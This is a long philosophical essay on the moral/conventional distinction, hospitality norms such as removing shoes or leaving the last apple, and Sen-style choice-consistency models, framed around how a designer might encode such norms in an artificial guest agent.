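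Shaun Nichols used the task with a story in which a dinner guest named Bill spits into his glass of water before drinking it. Participants tended to treat this like a moral offence, wrong even if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink, but they explained it by disgust, not harm. Nichols concluded that strong feeling, rather than harm as such, makes people treat a rule as more than conventional. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether Bill had negatively affected anyone. They found that 71% of participants thought he had affected the other guests, and that those who saw harm were more likely to say the hosts' permission made no difference. This is a serious problem for Nichols's reading. But Royzman and other colleagues later pointed out that some harms exist only because of a prevailing norm, as when wearing pyjamas to school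 upsets onlookers. A guest who breaks a custom can hurt the host's feelings in this way, so the presence of harm does not by itself show that a rule has a basis independent of custom.

### Whips, spankings and the law

Nearly all the harmful acts in these experiments were the kind that happen in a school playground, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, tested a wider range of harmful acts on 1,635 adults online. Each participant read one of nine pairs of related scenarios, in one of two orders. After each scenario, participants said whether the act was OK and rated it from 0, "not at all bad", to 9, "very bad". In six pairs, the act was the same in both scenarios, but the authorities forbade it in only one. In one of these pairs, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting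 other children, and the law and her principal forbid spanking in one scenario but allow it in the other.

| Act | "OK" when not forbidden | "OK" when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in training commandos | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Other sets varied the time or place. Roughly 10% of participants accepted an officer whipping a drunken sailor in 2004, but more than half accepted it when it was set 300 years ago. The gap was small for slavery: 11% accepted it in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% in the American South. For eating parts of dead relatives at a funeral, 74% said it was OK in a foreign culture and 56% said it was OK in Northern California, even though Nichols's theory implies that people generalise rules against acts that revolt them.

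Kelly and colleagues conclude that harmful acts do not reliably produce the moral pattern of answers. The percentages support this much better for some acts than for others. For whipping, prisoner abuse and hair-pulling, at least 78% still objected when nobody had forbidden the act. The order of the scenarios also made a significant difference in all but three cases, and Kelly and colleagues don't know how to interpret this. The spanking scenario changes two things at once, because a teacher who spanks against the law also disobeys legitimate instructions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with spanking but thinks teachers should obey the law would answer as the sceptics predict, without holding any moral rule against spanking that depends on authority.

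Defenders of the task have replied in several ways. Victor Kumar treats moral judgement as a natural kind, like water or gold, whose typical features science can discover, and argues that those features need not always occur together. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin suspect that some odd answers come from poor reasoning about hypothetical cases. In their experiment, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to condemn wearing pyjamas to work even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. Frank Hindriks and Hanno Sauer add a third class, "ethical" norms, to the scheme and reserve "moral" for norms that people regard as justifiable to everyone.

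Sackris reports that in later experiments by Margoni and Surian, people's answers depended on the wording of the question. They condemned a distant act when asked for their own judgement, but treated it more like a breach of convention when asked to judge it within the foreign setting. Quintelier and Fessler point out that someone who calls an act wrong everywhere may merely expect every society to have a custom against it. Sackris would drop the distinction between moral and conventional rules, largely because brain research has found no process peculiar to moral judgement. That is a good argument against a special moral faculty, but a weaker one against a difference between the rules. A person could use the same general reasoning to judge a chess move and a tax return, even though different kinds of rules apply to them.

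The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the success of the natural-kind defence "very much an open question". It also leaves open whether people in all cultures reserve the moral pattern for harm, injustice and violated rights. In a study by Richard Shweder and colleagues, orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, seemed to regard it as a moral offence for a widow to eat fish. Turiel and colleagues replied that the participants did see harm in it, because they believed that fish would arouse the widow and that her husband's spirit would suffer if she then had sex. But in two more recent studies, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked participants directly about harm, and the participants still showed the moral pattern for many acts that they themselves called harmless.

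### A difference of ground

In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), Southwood argues that moral and conventional judgements differ in the part that social practices play in grounding them. He calls this the "Grounds View", and rejects the views that moral judgements have a special form, such as being universal, or a special content, such as respect for persons. W. A. Edmundson, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2012, explains that these grounds are the ones the person judging has in mind or would offer if pressed, which may differ from the real explanation of why a norm binds. Someone who thinks that teachers mustn't spank children, but only because "we don't do that here", is making a conventional judgement about a harmful act. Turiel's third question can miss this, for the reason Quintelier and Fessler give.

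On this view, a conventional judgement is practice-dependent, meaning that its grounds must include a social practice, though they may also include moral considerations. A moral judgement is practice-independent, even if it mentions a practice. A practice can merely "activate the conditions" under which a moral principle applies. For example, driving on the right in Australia is wrong because it endangers people, and it is dangerous because the custom there is to keep left. But a driver who condemns it as dangerous is relying on a principle about danger, which would also condemn driving on the left in France.

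Edmundson raises the case of a don who defends passing the port to the left purely by appeal to some general value that the custom serves. This would seem to make the judgement moral, which is odd. Southwood answers that such a defence omits the fact that these are *our* practices, to which we are attached. That is plausible for dons, but Southwood also told Edmundson that outsiders cannot make the conventional judgements that constitute a group's norms. A Turkish host can judge "shoes off" on the ground that this is what we do here. An Italian visitor who reaches the same verdict needs another ground, perhaps the principle that one should respect people's wishes in their own home, which the custom only triggers. An artificial guest is an outsider in every house, so it could at best have the visitor's ground.

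### The four norms again

To find what a norm for guests rests on, one can imagine the custom gone and ask which obligations remain. If a household stops taking its shoes off, a guest may keep clean shoes on but still may not cross a pale rug in muddy boots, because one shouldn't spoil other people's things. Similarly, without the custom of leaving the last apple, a diner who has had two would still be wrong to take it when someone else has had none. If everyone has eaten enough, there is no longer any objection to taking it.

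The fridge norm is different because it depends on both respect for privacy and local practice. In a society where visitors freely opened any fridge, doing so would not invade anyone's privacy, although reading the host's diary still might. The norm of offering to wash up also depends on both a moral principle and a custom. A guest owes the host some thanks whatever the custom is, and custom makes offering to do the dishes a way to thank the host, who will probably refuse the offer.

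Suppose a designer uses Turiel's criteria to classify every norm as moral or conventional. The agent follows moral norms in every house, and no host can suspend them. For conventional norms, it looks up the custom of the house. If the fridge norm is moral, the agent refuses to fetch the milk when the host asks for it. If the norm is conventional and the agent has no record of this house's custom, nothing stops it from looking through the fridge. Classifying the shoes norm as conventional lets the agent cross the rug in muddy boots wherever people keep their shoes on, while classifying it as moral makes the agent take off clean shoes in Italy.

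Allowing a norm to be labelled both "moral" and "conventional" would help, but the designer would also have to state how the two grounds combine. Keeping one's shoes on is wrong if the household has a custom of removing them *or* the shoes would do damage. Opening the fridge uninvited is wrong because one should respect people's privacy *and* people here treat a fridge as private. If these customs lapse, a guest must still take off muddy boots but may open the fridge, so two norms with the same labels can need different changes when a custom ends.

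## Why a host's custom can bind a guest

A Turkish host can say that shoes come off because "this is what we do here". The guest isn't part of that "we" and needs another reason to comply, and it isn't obvious that there is one. The family's custom is a fact about the family, and many philosophers hold that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. Laura Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, therefore looks for a moral principle that would explain when and why something becomes a duty just because a norm requires it.

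### Custom as a trigger for ordinary duties

The simplest answer is that custom matters only through principles that people already accept. Valentini lists three such principles, which are not exposing others to the risk of harm, honouring their legitimate expectations, and not free riding on their cooperation. She calls this the "deflationary view". On this view, as *When in Rome…* (Testini, 2025) describes it, a norm causes people to behave in a certain way, and their behaviour then makes an independent principle apply. For example, once people drive on one side of the road, driving on the other side endangers them.

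This accounts for much of what a guest does. Outdoor shoes bring in dirt that the host has to clean up, the host expects guests in socks, and the other guests have taken the trouble to spare the carpet. But the fact that the household regards taking one's shoes off as required plays no part in these explanations.

In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini objects that such principles pick out things that often accompany a norm, and that a norm can apply without them. In one of her examples, her German father-in-law stops at a red light late at night, with no car, person or speed camera in sight, although driving through would harm nobody. In another, a waiter knows that a customer never tips, so leaving nothing would disappoint no expectation, but the norm still requires a tip. In a third, someone borrows a pot from outside a neighbour's tent, cooks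 lunch in it, and returns it clean before the owner comes back. The borrower should have asked, even though the pot is undamaged.

A deflationist could deny that driving through the red light is wrong. Valentini expects most southern Italians to say the same, and treats the case as fairly weak evidence. In *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, part of a symposium on her book, Klosko (2024) instead explains why the driver might feel obliged to stop. The law can coordinate large numbers of people only if they generally set aside their own views about what it should require. The driver sees no good reason to stop but recognises this general need to defer. Klosko thinks the same reasoning would handle Valentini's other cases, though he doesn't work out how.

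Deference also explains some of a guest's behaviour. A guest with new shoes may not know that a baby crawls on the floor, and is wise to trust the host's judgement. But suppose the host says, "I can see they're clean, but we take them off here." The guest now knows as much about the dirt as the host does, so the guest can defer only to the rule.

The waiter case depends on what "expect" means. The waiter doesn't predict a tip but may still feel entitled to one. If the deflationist says the customer should honour that entitlement, they have to say where it comes from, and the obvious source is the tipping norm itself.

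The pot is the hardest case for the deflationist. Someone who believes in natural property rights can explain it easily, but Valentini points out that a society could just as acceptably let people use each other's things when this does no harm. The best reply draws on Klosko's remarks about property. Local rules fill in the content of a general duty to respect what belongs to others, but all the duty's moral force comes from the general principle. This seems right, and it also fits the fridge case. However, it brings the deflationist close to Valentini's view, because a local rule now decides whether the borrower wrongs the owner even though nobody is worse off.

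### Respect for other people's commitments

Valentini feels that she ought to take her shoes off in a Hindu temple even if they have never touched the street. Her reason is respect for the people committed to the rule. Under her "agency-respect principle", we have a duty to respect other people's commitments as long as these are authentic and morally permissible and respecting them isn't too great a burden on us. The duty is *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it.

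For Valentini, a commitment is a robust intention, one that people don't drop as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A norm exists when enough people in some context believe that everyone there ought to do something, robustly intend this to be a general standard, and know this about each other. Anyone who breaks the norm therefore fails to respect these people's commitments. A commitment is authentic if the people who hold it don't feel alienated from it when they reflect on it. One test is whether they would keep it if nobody punished breaches. A commitment is permissible if it is consistent with treating others as free and equal. Valentini leaves the exact details of both conditions open. The duty to respect a commitment is stronger when the commitment is more central to someone's life, so it is stronger for religious rules than for bus queues.

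Suppose the members of a family believe that nobody should wear shoes in their house, and would still believe it even if nobody ever disapproved when someone did. The rule demeans nobody, and following it takes a guest a minute and may mean cold feet. All the conditions hold, so the guest has a duty to take their shoes off, whether the shoes are old or new. A guest who can't walk without orthopaedic shoes has no such duty, because the burden would be too great. A guest who hears someone choking in the living room still has the duty, but helping that person is more important. If the family wears socks indoors merely out of habit, there is no norm to respect.

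Valentini separates people's reasons for supporting a norm from the reason it binds others. The family may have adopted the rule to keep the carpet clean, but on her view the guest complies out of respect for the family, so it matters what the family is committed to. In her own example of a duty to take one's shoes off in someone's home, the host is committed to hygiene. A guest who kept on spotless new shoes might respect that commitment, but would not respect a commitment to the rule itself. The guest couldn't tell which commitment a host has by watching the host take off their shoes.

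Suppose that in another house the women eat only after the men and boys have had enough, and the family expects visiting women to wait too. The men's commitment to this custom is impermissible because it denies women equal standing. The women may also support the custom, but Valentini discusses a similar norm among some South Asian women, whose support several commentators regard as coerced because it developed under oppression. If the same is true in this house, the women's commitment isn't authentic. A visitor therefore has no duty to wait, not even a weak one. She might still wait if the host would otherwise punish his daughter, but her reason would be to prevent harm, as a deflationist would recommend.

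Guests have commitments too. Valentini imagines a Japanese tourist in a German restaurant who is uncomfortable about tipping. She thinks he should tip even if his commitment to not tipping is deeper than the locals' commitment to tipping, because strangers can't know one another's commitments and following local norms is a reasonable default. She makes an exception for private settings, where people know each other's commitments well. A host who knows that an old friend hates going without shoes therefore has some reason to let the friend keep them on.

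### A neighbour in a flag

In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, another contribution to the symposium, Nieswandt (2024) imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning dressed only in the national flag. All the residents know from leaflets that the neighbour would like passers-by to stand to attention. The wish is sincere, harmless and easy to satisfy, but Nieswandt thinks nobody has even a weak duty to satisfy it. She asks why, if other people's commitments create duties, it should matter whether those commitments belong to a shared practice.

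Like this neighbour, a host who lives alone and wants shoes off indoors has no shared practice to support the request. Most guests would still think they should comply. The difference is probably that the host is at home, whereas the street belongs to everyone. Valentini comes close to this when she says guests should adjust to how someone wants to run their home. But the duty then depends on the host's standing to make rules there, and her principle covers only commitments.

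Nieswandt also doubts that the conditions are definite enough to guide anyone. Standing for a national anthem takes little effort, but a pacifist may find it a heavy symbolic burden. In another example, a baker's apprentice refuses to serve customers who bring plastic bags, and one could argue either way about whether the baker has to accommodate the refusal. A designer would find it hard to put a number on "not too costly", but this is less of a problem for Valentini's explanation of why norms bind, since a duty can depend on how burdensome it is even if nobody can say exactly how much is too much. Nieswandt grants that it would be unfair to demand a hard-and-fast criterion.

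Klosko objects that duties of this kind are too weak to explain why citizens must obey the law, which can demand much of their income or even their lives. He also notes that Valentini's favourite examples, such as the temple and the British bus queue, involve outsiders who can't see what the norm is for. These are good objections to a theory of political obligation, but the theory may suit hospitality better than the state, because a guest is an outsider and the duty to take one's shoes off is weak. Valentini replies to all five contributors to the symposium in *Response to My Critics* (2024).

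### Three rival explanations

Margaret Gilbert derives the force of norms from joint commitments. People make a joint commitment when each expresses readiness to commit to a requirement together with the others, and all of them know this. Each then has a right to the others' conformity. In Gilbert's view, even members of a Mafia-style organisation have such obligations to one another, although moral demands outweigh them. Valentini finds it odd to say that strangers in a queue have committed to anything together, but she allows that the account may work for small groups. At a dinner party, a guest who accepts the invitation and takes off their shoes as the others do may well count as having joined a commitment. A courier who carries a parcel into the kitchen has made no such commitment, but surely has some reason to ask whether to take off their shoes.

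David Owens thinks that obligations can be good for people in themselves. According to Testini, Owens observes that his daughter usually needs his help to be something he owes her out of loyalty. This idea fits a guest's offer to wash up. Even if the host refuses and the guest washes no dishes, the evening may be better for both of them if they owe each other something.

Valentini objects that a fact about what is good for us can't by itself create a duty. Testini adds that such goods can justify accepting a norm without requiring anyone to accept it. Owens would then have to say that a well-meaning tourist who forgets to take off their shoes in a temple is more blameworthy than one who never cared, because only the well-meaning tourist had accepted the rule. Most people would say that the tourist who never cared is more blameworthy.

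Nieswandt (2018), in *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?*, argues that if the rules of a justified practice require someone to do a thing given a certain fact, that fact is the reason they must do it. Football has an offside rule because the game is livelier with it, but the referee disallowed Wambach's goal against Colombia in 2015 because she was offside, not because her goal made the game dull. Likewise, a guest must take off their shoes because they have come into this house as a guest. The practice has to be justified, but its justification is only a background condition, not the guest's reason.

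This account identifies the right victim. Someone who breaks a promise wrongs the person they made it to, not everyone who benefits from the practice of promising. Similarly, a guest who wears muddy boots in the house wrongs the host. Valentini considers the formula reverse-engineered to give the desired result, and Nieswandt replies that it applies equally to games, grammar and law. A guest might still ask why the rules of someone else's practice apply to them. Nieswandt holds that calling a practice justified already means calling its rules binding, but this will probably not satisfy a guest who doubts that they are.

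### Duties that come with a role

*All Together Now*, a paper on the duties of friends, relatives and co-workers, argues that occupying a socially recognised role is enough to create moral duties. People need social institutions to obtain important goods, and institutions work by giving people roles with norms attached. Each of these norms is therefore presumptively binding, unless following it would typically violate weightier moral considerations. The paper compares this with the law, where nobody has to justify every statute separately if a society needs some legal system and the one it has is sufficiently just. Foot-binding fails the moral condition, so parents never had even a defeasible duty to bind their daughters' feet.

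On this view, if hospitality is worth having and the custom of offering to wash up isn't objectionable, anyone who is a guest has a duty to offer. The duty doesn't depend on whether the offer does any good or whether this particular host cares.

*All Together Now* also argues that such norms can't normally depend on facts that participants cannot observe, or on very unusual circumstances, because people could not then coordinate. In one of its examples, the Azande tested whether a suspect was a witch by giving poison to an animal, and took the animal's death to mean yes. There were no witches, but the practice survived because everyone could see whether the animal had died. Similarly, a role can require a guest to offer help, but hardly to offer it only when the host is secretly exhausted. This helps designers, because their agents would mostly need facts that a bystander could check. Valentini's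 authenticity condition is much harder to check, since it concerns what people would think on reflection.

Custom can also settle what a role requires when moral principles leave this open. *Limited Conventions about Morals* (Ferreira, 2017) examines cases in which the best act depends on what others do and principles don't single out one option. Standing in line, for instance, gets a customer served in most shops but may fail at a crowded bar. Gratitude doesn't determine whether a guest should offer to wash up, bring flowers or send a note the next day. Others may not notice if a guest invents a private way of saying thank you.

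### A principle, a social fact and two tests

T. M. Scanlon, whom Nieswandt quotes, says conventionalist accounts of obligation have two stages, a social practice and then a moral judgement that, given the practice, certain behaviour is wrong. Most of the accounts above have this structure, in which a general principle and a social fact together yield a particular duty. In Valentini's version, the principle is to respect people's authentic and permissible commitments when this isn't too burdensome. The social fact is that this family is committed to a rule against shoes indoors, and the resulting duty is to take one's shoes off in their home. Nieswandt denies that any general principle connects the fact to the duty, but she still requires both a fact and a justified practice.

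This shape suggests two tests for a formal ethical agent. In the removal test, the designer deletes the social fact, holds everything else fixed and checks that the duty lapses. Valentini does something similar when she moves the red light from rural Germany to Naples, where she says no norm requires drivers to obey traffic signals. Driving through a red light on an empty street there is not wrong. In the simulated guest's case, the house and the pale carpet stay the same and the guest's shoes are clean, but the family has dropped its rule. The guest should be free to keep its shoes on. An agent that takes them off to protect the floor fails this test, as does one that relies on an old list of addresses where the rule applied.

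In the bad-practice test, the custom is still in force but unjust, and the agent should find no duty to follow it. An agent that complies with whatever "this household does" passes the removal test but fails this one, because it would have the women wait for their dinner. An agent that recognises a duty and then overrides it also fails, because an overridden duty can leave something owing. In Valentini's example, a president who breaks a surveillance law for good reasons still seems to owe citizens an explanation. A woman who sits down to eat with the men owes nobody an explanation. Gilbert would disagree about people who are party to a joint commitment, because on her account their obligation remains even if morality outweighs it.

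The accounts also differ over which fact the designer should delete in the removal test.

| Account | What must be true for the guest to have the duty |
|---|---|
| Deflationary view | Keeping shoes on would cause harm, disappoint a legitimate expectation or be unfair |
| Valentini | Enough people in the house are publicly committed to the rule |
| Gilbert | The guest has joined the others in a commitment to the rule |
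| Owens | The rule has social recognition, and it is good for guest and host to have this obligation |
| Nieswandt | The rules of a justified practice apply to someone in the guest's position |
| *All Together Now* | The norm belongs to the socially recognised role of guest |

Suppose four flatmates always take their shoes off, but each does so only because they think the other three insist on it. The proposition "this household takes its shoes off" is true. For Valentini, however, people who follow a rule only out of respect for its supporters are not supporters themselves, so this flat has no norm and a guest has no duty to respect one. A deflationist could reply that the flatmates still expect guests to take their shoes off, and that a guest should not disappoint them.

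A designer also has to decide whose norms apply. Valentini takes the context of a norm as given, but a Turkish family living in Milan belongs to several contexts at once. An agent visiting their home will keep its shoes on if it looks up the city's custom, but take them off if it looks up the household's.

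## The last apple: whether a consequence can include how it was chosen

Once an agent knows whose custom applies to shoes, the answer stays the same all evening, but whether a guest should take an apple depends on what else is in the bowl. A guest may take an apple from a bowl of two but should leave that same apple if it is the last one. Describing the result only as "the guest has an apple" leaves out what else the guest could have taken.

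### Two choices that no ranking produces

Economists had long assumed that one can tell whether someone chooses consistently just by comparing their choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, used the apple to argue that this is confused. His diner takes nothing (x) rather than the one apple left in the basket (y), but she would have taken y if the basket had held another apple (z). A choice function C states what a person chooses from each menu, or set of available options. Hers includes

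- C({x, y}) = {x}
- C({x, y, z}) = {y}

As Bossert and Suzumura point out, this pair of choices violates most of the standard consistency conditions. Three of them are easy to check:

- Sen's own condition α requires that if someone chooses an option from a menu, they also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. The diner chooses y from the longer menu but not from the shorter one.
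- The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if someone chooses one option and rejects another, they never do the reverse on a different menu. The diner takes x and rejects y, then takes y and rejects x.
- Arrow's axiom requires that if the shorter menu still contains any of the options someone chose from the longer one, they choose exactly those. For the diner that would be y, but she chooses x.

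The strong axiom of revealed preference extends the weak axiom to chains of choices, so she violates that too.

No fixed ranking of x, y and z can produce both choices. A ranking produces a person's choices if, on every menu, they pick every option that ranks at least as high as all the others. For the diner to pick y from the longer menu, y must rank at least as high as x. But then y also ranks at least as high as everything on the shorter menu, so it would be among her choices there too, even if tied with x. The same is true if she is indifferent between the two apples, so that C({x, y, z}) = {y, z}, because y is still among her choices.

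Anyone familiar with dinner-party manners can see that the diner is rational, but an economist who knew only these two choices would have to call her irrational. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

A menu can also affect a choice by providing information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the longer menu reveals what kind of house it is. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, separate such cases from the apple case. One can state the objection to drug users' houses without mentioning a menu, so a formal agent could handle the tea case by revising its beliefs about the house.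 The diner learns nothing new about the first apple from seeing a second, and one can't state the norm against taking the last apple without mentioning what else is in the basket.

### The result and how it came about

In a 1997 article, Sen distinguished two senses of "outcome". The "culmination outcome" is the bare result, such as who ends up with which fruit. The "comprehensive outcome" also includes the act that led to it, the menu and the person who chose. Sen imagines a garden party where one chair is clearly the most comfortable. A guest may be delighted to sit in it if the host insists, but would not rush to claim it. The culmination outcome is the same either way, because the guest ends up in that chair.

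Suppose a bowl holds two apples, and a guest and another diner take one each. Nobody can object if the guest goes first, but a guest who goes second takes the last apple. Either way, the evening ends with an empty bowl and one apple each, so a rule based only on the culmination outcome has to treat both evenings alike.

One way to model the polite diner is to let her preferences range over comprehensive outcomes, so that she prefers having nothing to having an apple that she got by taking the last one. Sen also describes a self-imposed constraint that leaves her ranking alone. On this model she ranks an apple above nothing, but she first reduces the menu S to a subset K(S) of options she permits herself. She then takes a permitted option to which she prefers no other permitted option. With one apple in the basket, K({x, y}) = {x}, and she takes nothing. With two, K({x, y, z}) contains all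 three options, and she takes an apple.

Both models give the same choices, but in one the diner doesn't want the last apple on these terms, and in the other the diner wants it and holds back. An observer who saw only what each diner took couldn't tell them apart.

### Redescribing the options

Many philosophers and economists think the apparent inconsistency comes from a poor description of the options. Philip Pettit, for example, holds that people want things for the properties they have. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" differ in a property that a polite diner cares about, so they are different options. On this description, she chooses nothing over taking the last apple, and taking one of two apples over nothing. The following ranking produces both choices:

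taking one of two apples > taking nothing > taking the last apple

Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a general method for such redescriptions. They pair each option with the menu it is chosen from, and group together pairs that are indistinguishable in the respects relevant to the norm. Taking an apple from a bowl of two is indistinguishable from taking it from a bowl of three, but not from taking it from a bowl of one. Each group becomes a new option. They prove that this procedure never makes a consistent chooser inconsistent, although it can make an inconsistent chooser consistent.

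Two acts can be equally rude and still count as different options. In one example, a hostess has told her guests that she bought the pears but grew the apples herself, with much care. Taking a pear from her full tray might be just as bad as taking the only pear from someone else's. The method distinguishes these acts because different facts make them rude. This is useful to a designer who wants the agent to reach the right verdict for the right reason.

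### How fine may a description be?

One worry is that describing options finely enough makes any behaviour consistent. Suppose a diner takes an apple from a bowl of two, nothing from a bowl of three, an apple from a bowl of four and nothing from a bowl of five. If her options are "taking one of two apples", "taking one of three apples" and so on, no apple-taking option appears on more than one of these menus, so her choices cannot conflict. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that if the description of each option includes the whole menu, no choice function can violate any of the consistency conditions, which makes the conditions trivial.

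Coarser descriptions do rule out some patterns of choice as inconsistent. If descriptions distinguish only the last apple from any other, the same diner is inconsistent, because she ranks taking an apple that is not the last both above and below taking nothing. Redescription therefore explains the polite diner's behaviour only if something limits which features a description may include.

John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Consideration for the other diners makes it rational to care whether an apple is the last one, but it is hard to see why anyone should care whether the number of apples is odd. This limit is sensible, but adopting it means conceding Sen's main point, because we have to judge what counts as a good reason before we can describe the options and check whether the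 choices are consistent.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, propose a psychological limit instead. The modeller lists properties that could plausibly matter to the agent, much as a statistician selects variables for a regression. Some properties belong only to the option, such as being a big fruit, and some only to the context, such as whether the basket contains anything covered in chocolate. Others are relational, such as not being the last fruit of its kind, which is what "polite" means in their example. The agent ranks bundles of these properties and chooses the option whose bundle ranks highest.

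Dietrich and List's imaginary guest, Polite Pauline, ranks every polite option above every impolite one and prefers bigger fruit within each group. If a basket holds two small apples and one big banana, she takes a small apple. Because the same properties can occur in new combinations, this account also predicts her choice from a basket that nobody has seen her choose from. Describing every option by its full menu would not allow that prediction. They exclude properties as specific as "this option in this context" unless there is a special reason to include them, since otherwise the claim that people choose for reasons becomes a tautology.

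Another guest, Weak-willed William, chooses like Pauline until he smells chocolate, and then stops being polite. Offered two small apples and a big banana, he takes a small apple. If someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the basket, he takes the banana. His choices depend on the menu for two reasons. Like Pauline, he cares how a fruit relates to the basket, but the basket also affects whether he cares. Dietrich and List count Pauline's kind of dependence as sophisticated, and associate William's with limited rationality. A model that gave the fruit a new description for each basket would miss this difference. It would also miss the ordinary sense in which a slice of cake remains the same slice when someone puts a bigger one next to it.

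Even with these limits, more than one description fits the choices. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model that included only the colour of the cup would still predict the preference correctly. In the same way, "the basket holds an even number of apples" separates Sen's two menus just as well as "the basket holds more than one apple". Adding a third apple would show that the first description is wrong, but other coincidences could go unnoticed for years. If a waiter always removed the tongs when one piece was left, an agent that simply never took food without tongs would never take the last piece at that restaurant.

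### Adding the norm to the choice function

In 1996, Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner suggested a rule that changes how a person uses their ranking instead of changing the options. The person takes the best option unless it is uniquely the best, in which case they take the second best. Bossert and Suzumura object that this gives odd results when a basket contains one apple and one orange. A guest who prefers apples would leave the apple and take the orange, but everyone else at the table might prefer oranges.

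Bossert and Suzumura keep both the options and the ordinary ranking, and add the norm as a separate object. A norm N is a set of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. The only restriction is that N must leave at least one permitted option on every menu. For Sen's diner, N contains the single pair ({x, y}, y). A choice function is "norm-conditionally rationalizable" if, for some "at least as good as" relation between the options, it picks from every menu exactly those permitted options that are at least as good as all the other permitted ones.

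Their main result is a test for whether such a relation exists, given the norm and the person's choices. Choosing a from a menus on which the norm permits b reveals that a is at least as good as b. The relation exists if and only if the person always chooses a permitted option when their choices, taken together, have revealed that it is at least as good as every permitted option on the menu. This version of the test allows the relation to contain cycles. For a proper ranking, the test must also count comparisons revealed through chains, so that if a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.

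Sen's diner passes both versions. When she takes nothing from the shorter menu, her choice reveals nothing about y, because the norm forbids taking y there. When she takes y from the longer menu, her choice reveals that y is at least as good as x and z. A ranking with y at the top therefore produces both choices. If N is empty, the theory reduces to the ordinary one, and she fails.

However, a norm can make any behaviour look consistent just as easily as a description can. Whatever a person chooses, we can let N forbid everything they didn't choose on each menu. The norm then permits only what they chose, and a ranking on which all options tie will produce their choices. The diner who takes apples only from even-numbered bowls counts as consistent if her norm forbids taking one from an odd-numbered bowl. The result is therefore informative only if someone knows the norm before looking at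 the choices. Bossert and Suzumura don't claim that every set of pairs is a sensible norm, but their theorems give no way to tell which ones are.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object instead that this agent never breaks a norm. They imagine a guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. He might take the only mango on the tray, although he would leave the only pear. Redescription can represent him by ranking taking the last mango above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last pear. In Bossert and Suzumura's framework, a norm that forbids both fruits removes them before the ranking is applied, so how much he wants the mango makes no difference. Designers of artificial agents may accept this when a guest merely wants the fruit, but it would matter if a diabetic guest needed the last apple.

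The two groups also disagree about what the formal work achieves. Bossert and Suzumura say that it allows the ordinary theory of rational choice and Sen's criticism to coexist peacefully. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reply that it does not answer Sen's criticism, because a theorist can choose the right reformulation only by knowing which norms the person cares about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues seem to be right, since both approaches start from a norm that somebody has already identified.

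### Which propositions the agent needs

The natural way to write the apple norm as a rule about consequences is to use the proposition "no apple is left". In Wyner and colleagues' value-filter model, a designer would give this proposition a low score for respect, so that the filter excludes any act that makes it true. Acts in that model have fixed effects, so "take an apple" must be split into two acts, one for when other apples remain and one for when none do. The agent then gives the right answer in both of Sen's cases. It also gives the right answer when two diners share two apples, because the filter depends on what each act changes and only the second diner's act empties the bowl.

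But "no apple is left" also comes true when nobody has been rude. The host may tell the guest to finish the bowl, the agent may be at home eating its own last apple, or it may be visiting a family in which nobody minds who finishes the fruit. The rule would exclude taking the apple in all three situations. It can also allow rude behavior. An agent that ate half of the last apple and put the rest back could argue that an apple was still left, but its hosts would be unlikely to accept this.

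To leave the apple when it should, and only then, the agent needs at least four facts in its description of the state before it acts:

- the bowl holds exactly one apple;
- the agent is a guest at this table;
- people at this table leave the last apple;
- the host has not invited the agent to take it.

The designer can combine the four facts into a single proposition, "a guest has taken the last apple uninvited at a table where people leave it", and give that the low score instead. Since each fact can be true or false, "take an apple" splits into sixteen acts, and the filter excludes only the one that makes this proposition true. Leaving the apple makes no new proposition true, so it always passes.

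Formally, this is still a consequence rule, because it rules out an act on the grounds that the act makes a proposition true. But the proposition describes little of what happens afterwards. It becomes true the moment the guest takes the apple, because of facts that already held, and it stays true even if the host fetches another six from the kitchen. We can turn any prohibition into a consequence rule this way. "Never do A in situation B" becomes "never make it true that someone has done A in situation B".

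Philosophers call this move "consequentializing" a moral theory, and some think it works for every plausible theory. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) use Sen's cake example to argue that it has limits. If a polite guest may take any slice except the biggest, the guest may take the medium slice when there is a bigger one, but not when the only other slice is smaller. No ranking of the slices gives both verdicts. Building the whole situation into each option removes the difficulty, but only in the trivial way that also made the erratic diner consistent.

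Dietrich and List also observe that two theories can permit exactly the same acts and disagree about why. Some philosophers, such as Jamie Dreier, think such disagreements matter little, but Dietrich and List think they should matter more to anyone who cares about moral reasons. They call a theory "teleological" if it permits whichever available acts are best, and they allow that what makes an act best may include how it relates to the context as well as its consequences. The apple rule also depends on context, because it depends on how the act relates to the bowl and the table. It is about consequences only if an act's consequences include the fact that someone performed it in those circumstances.

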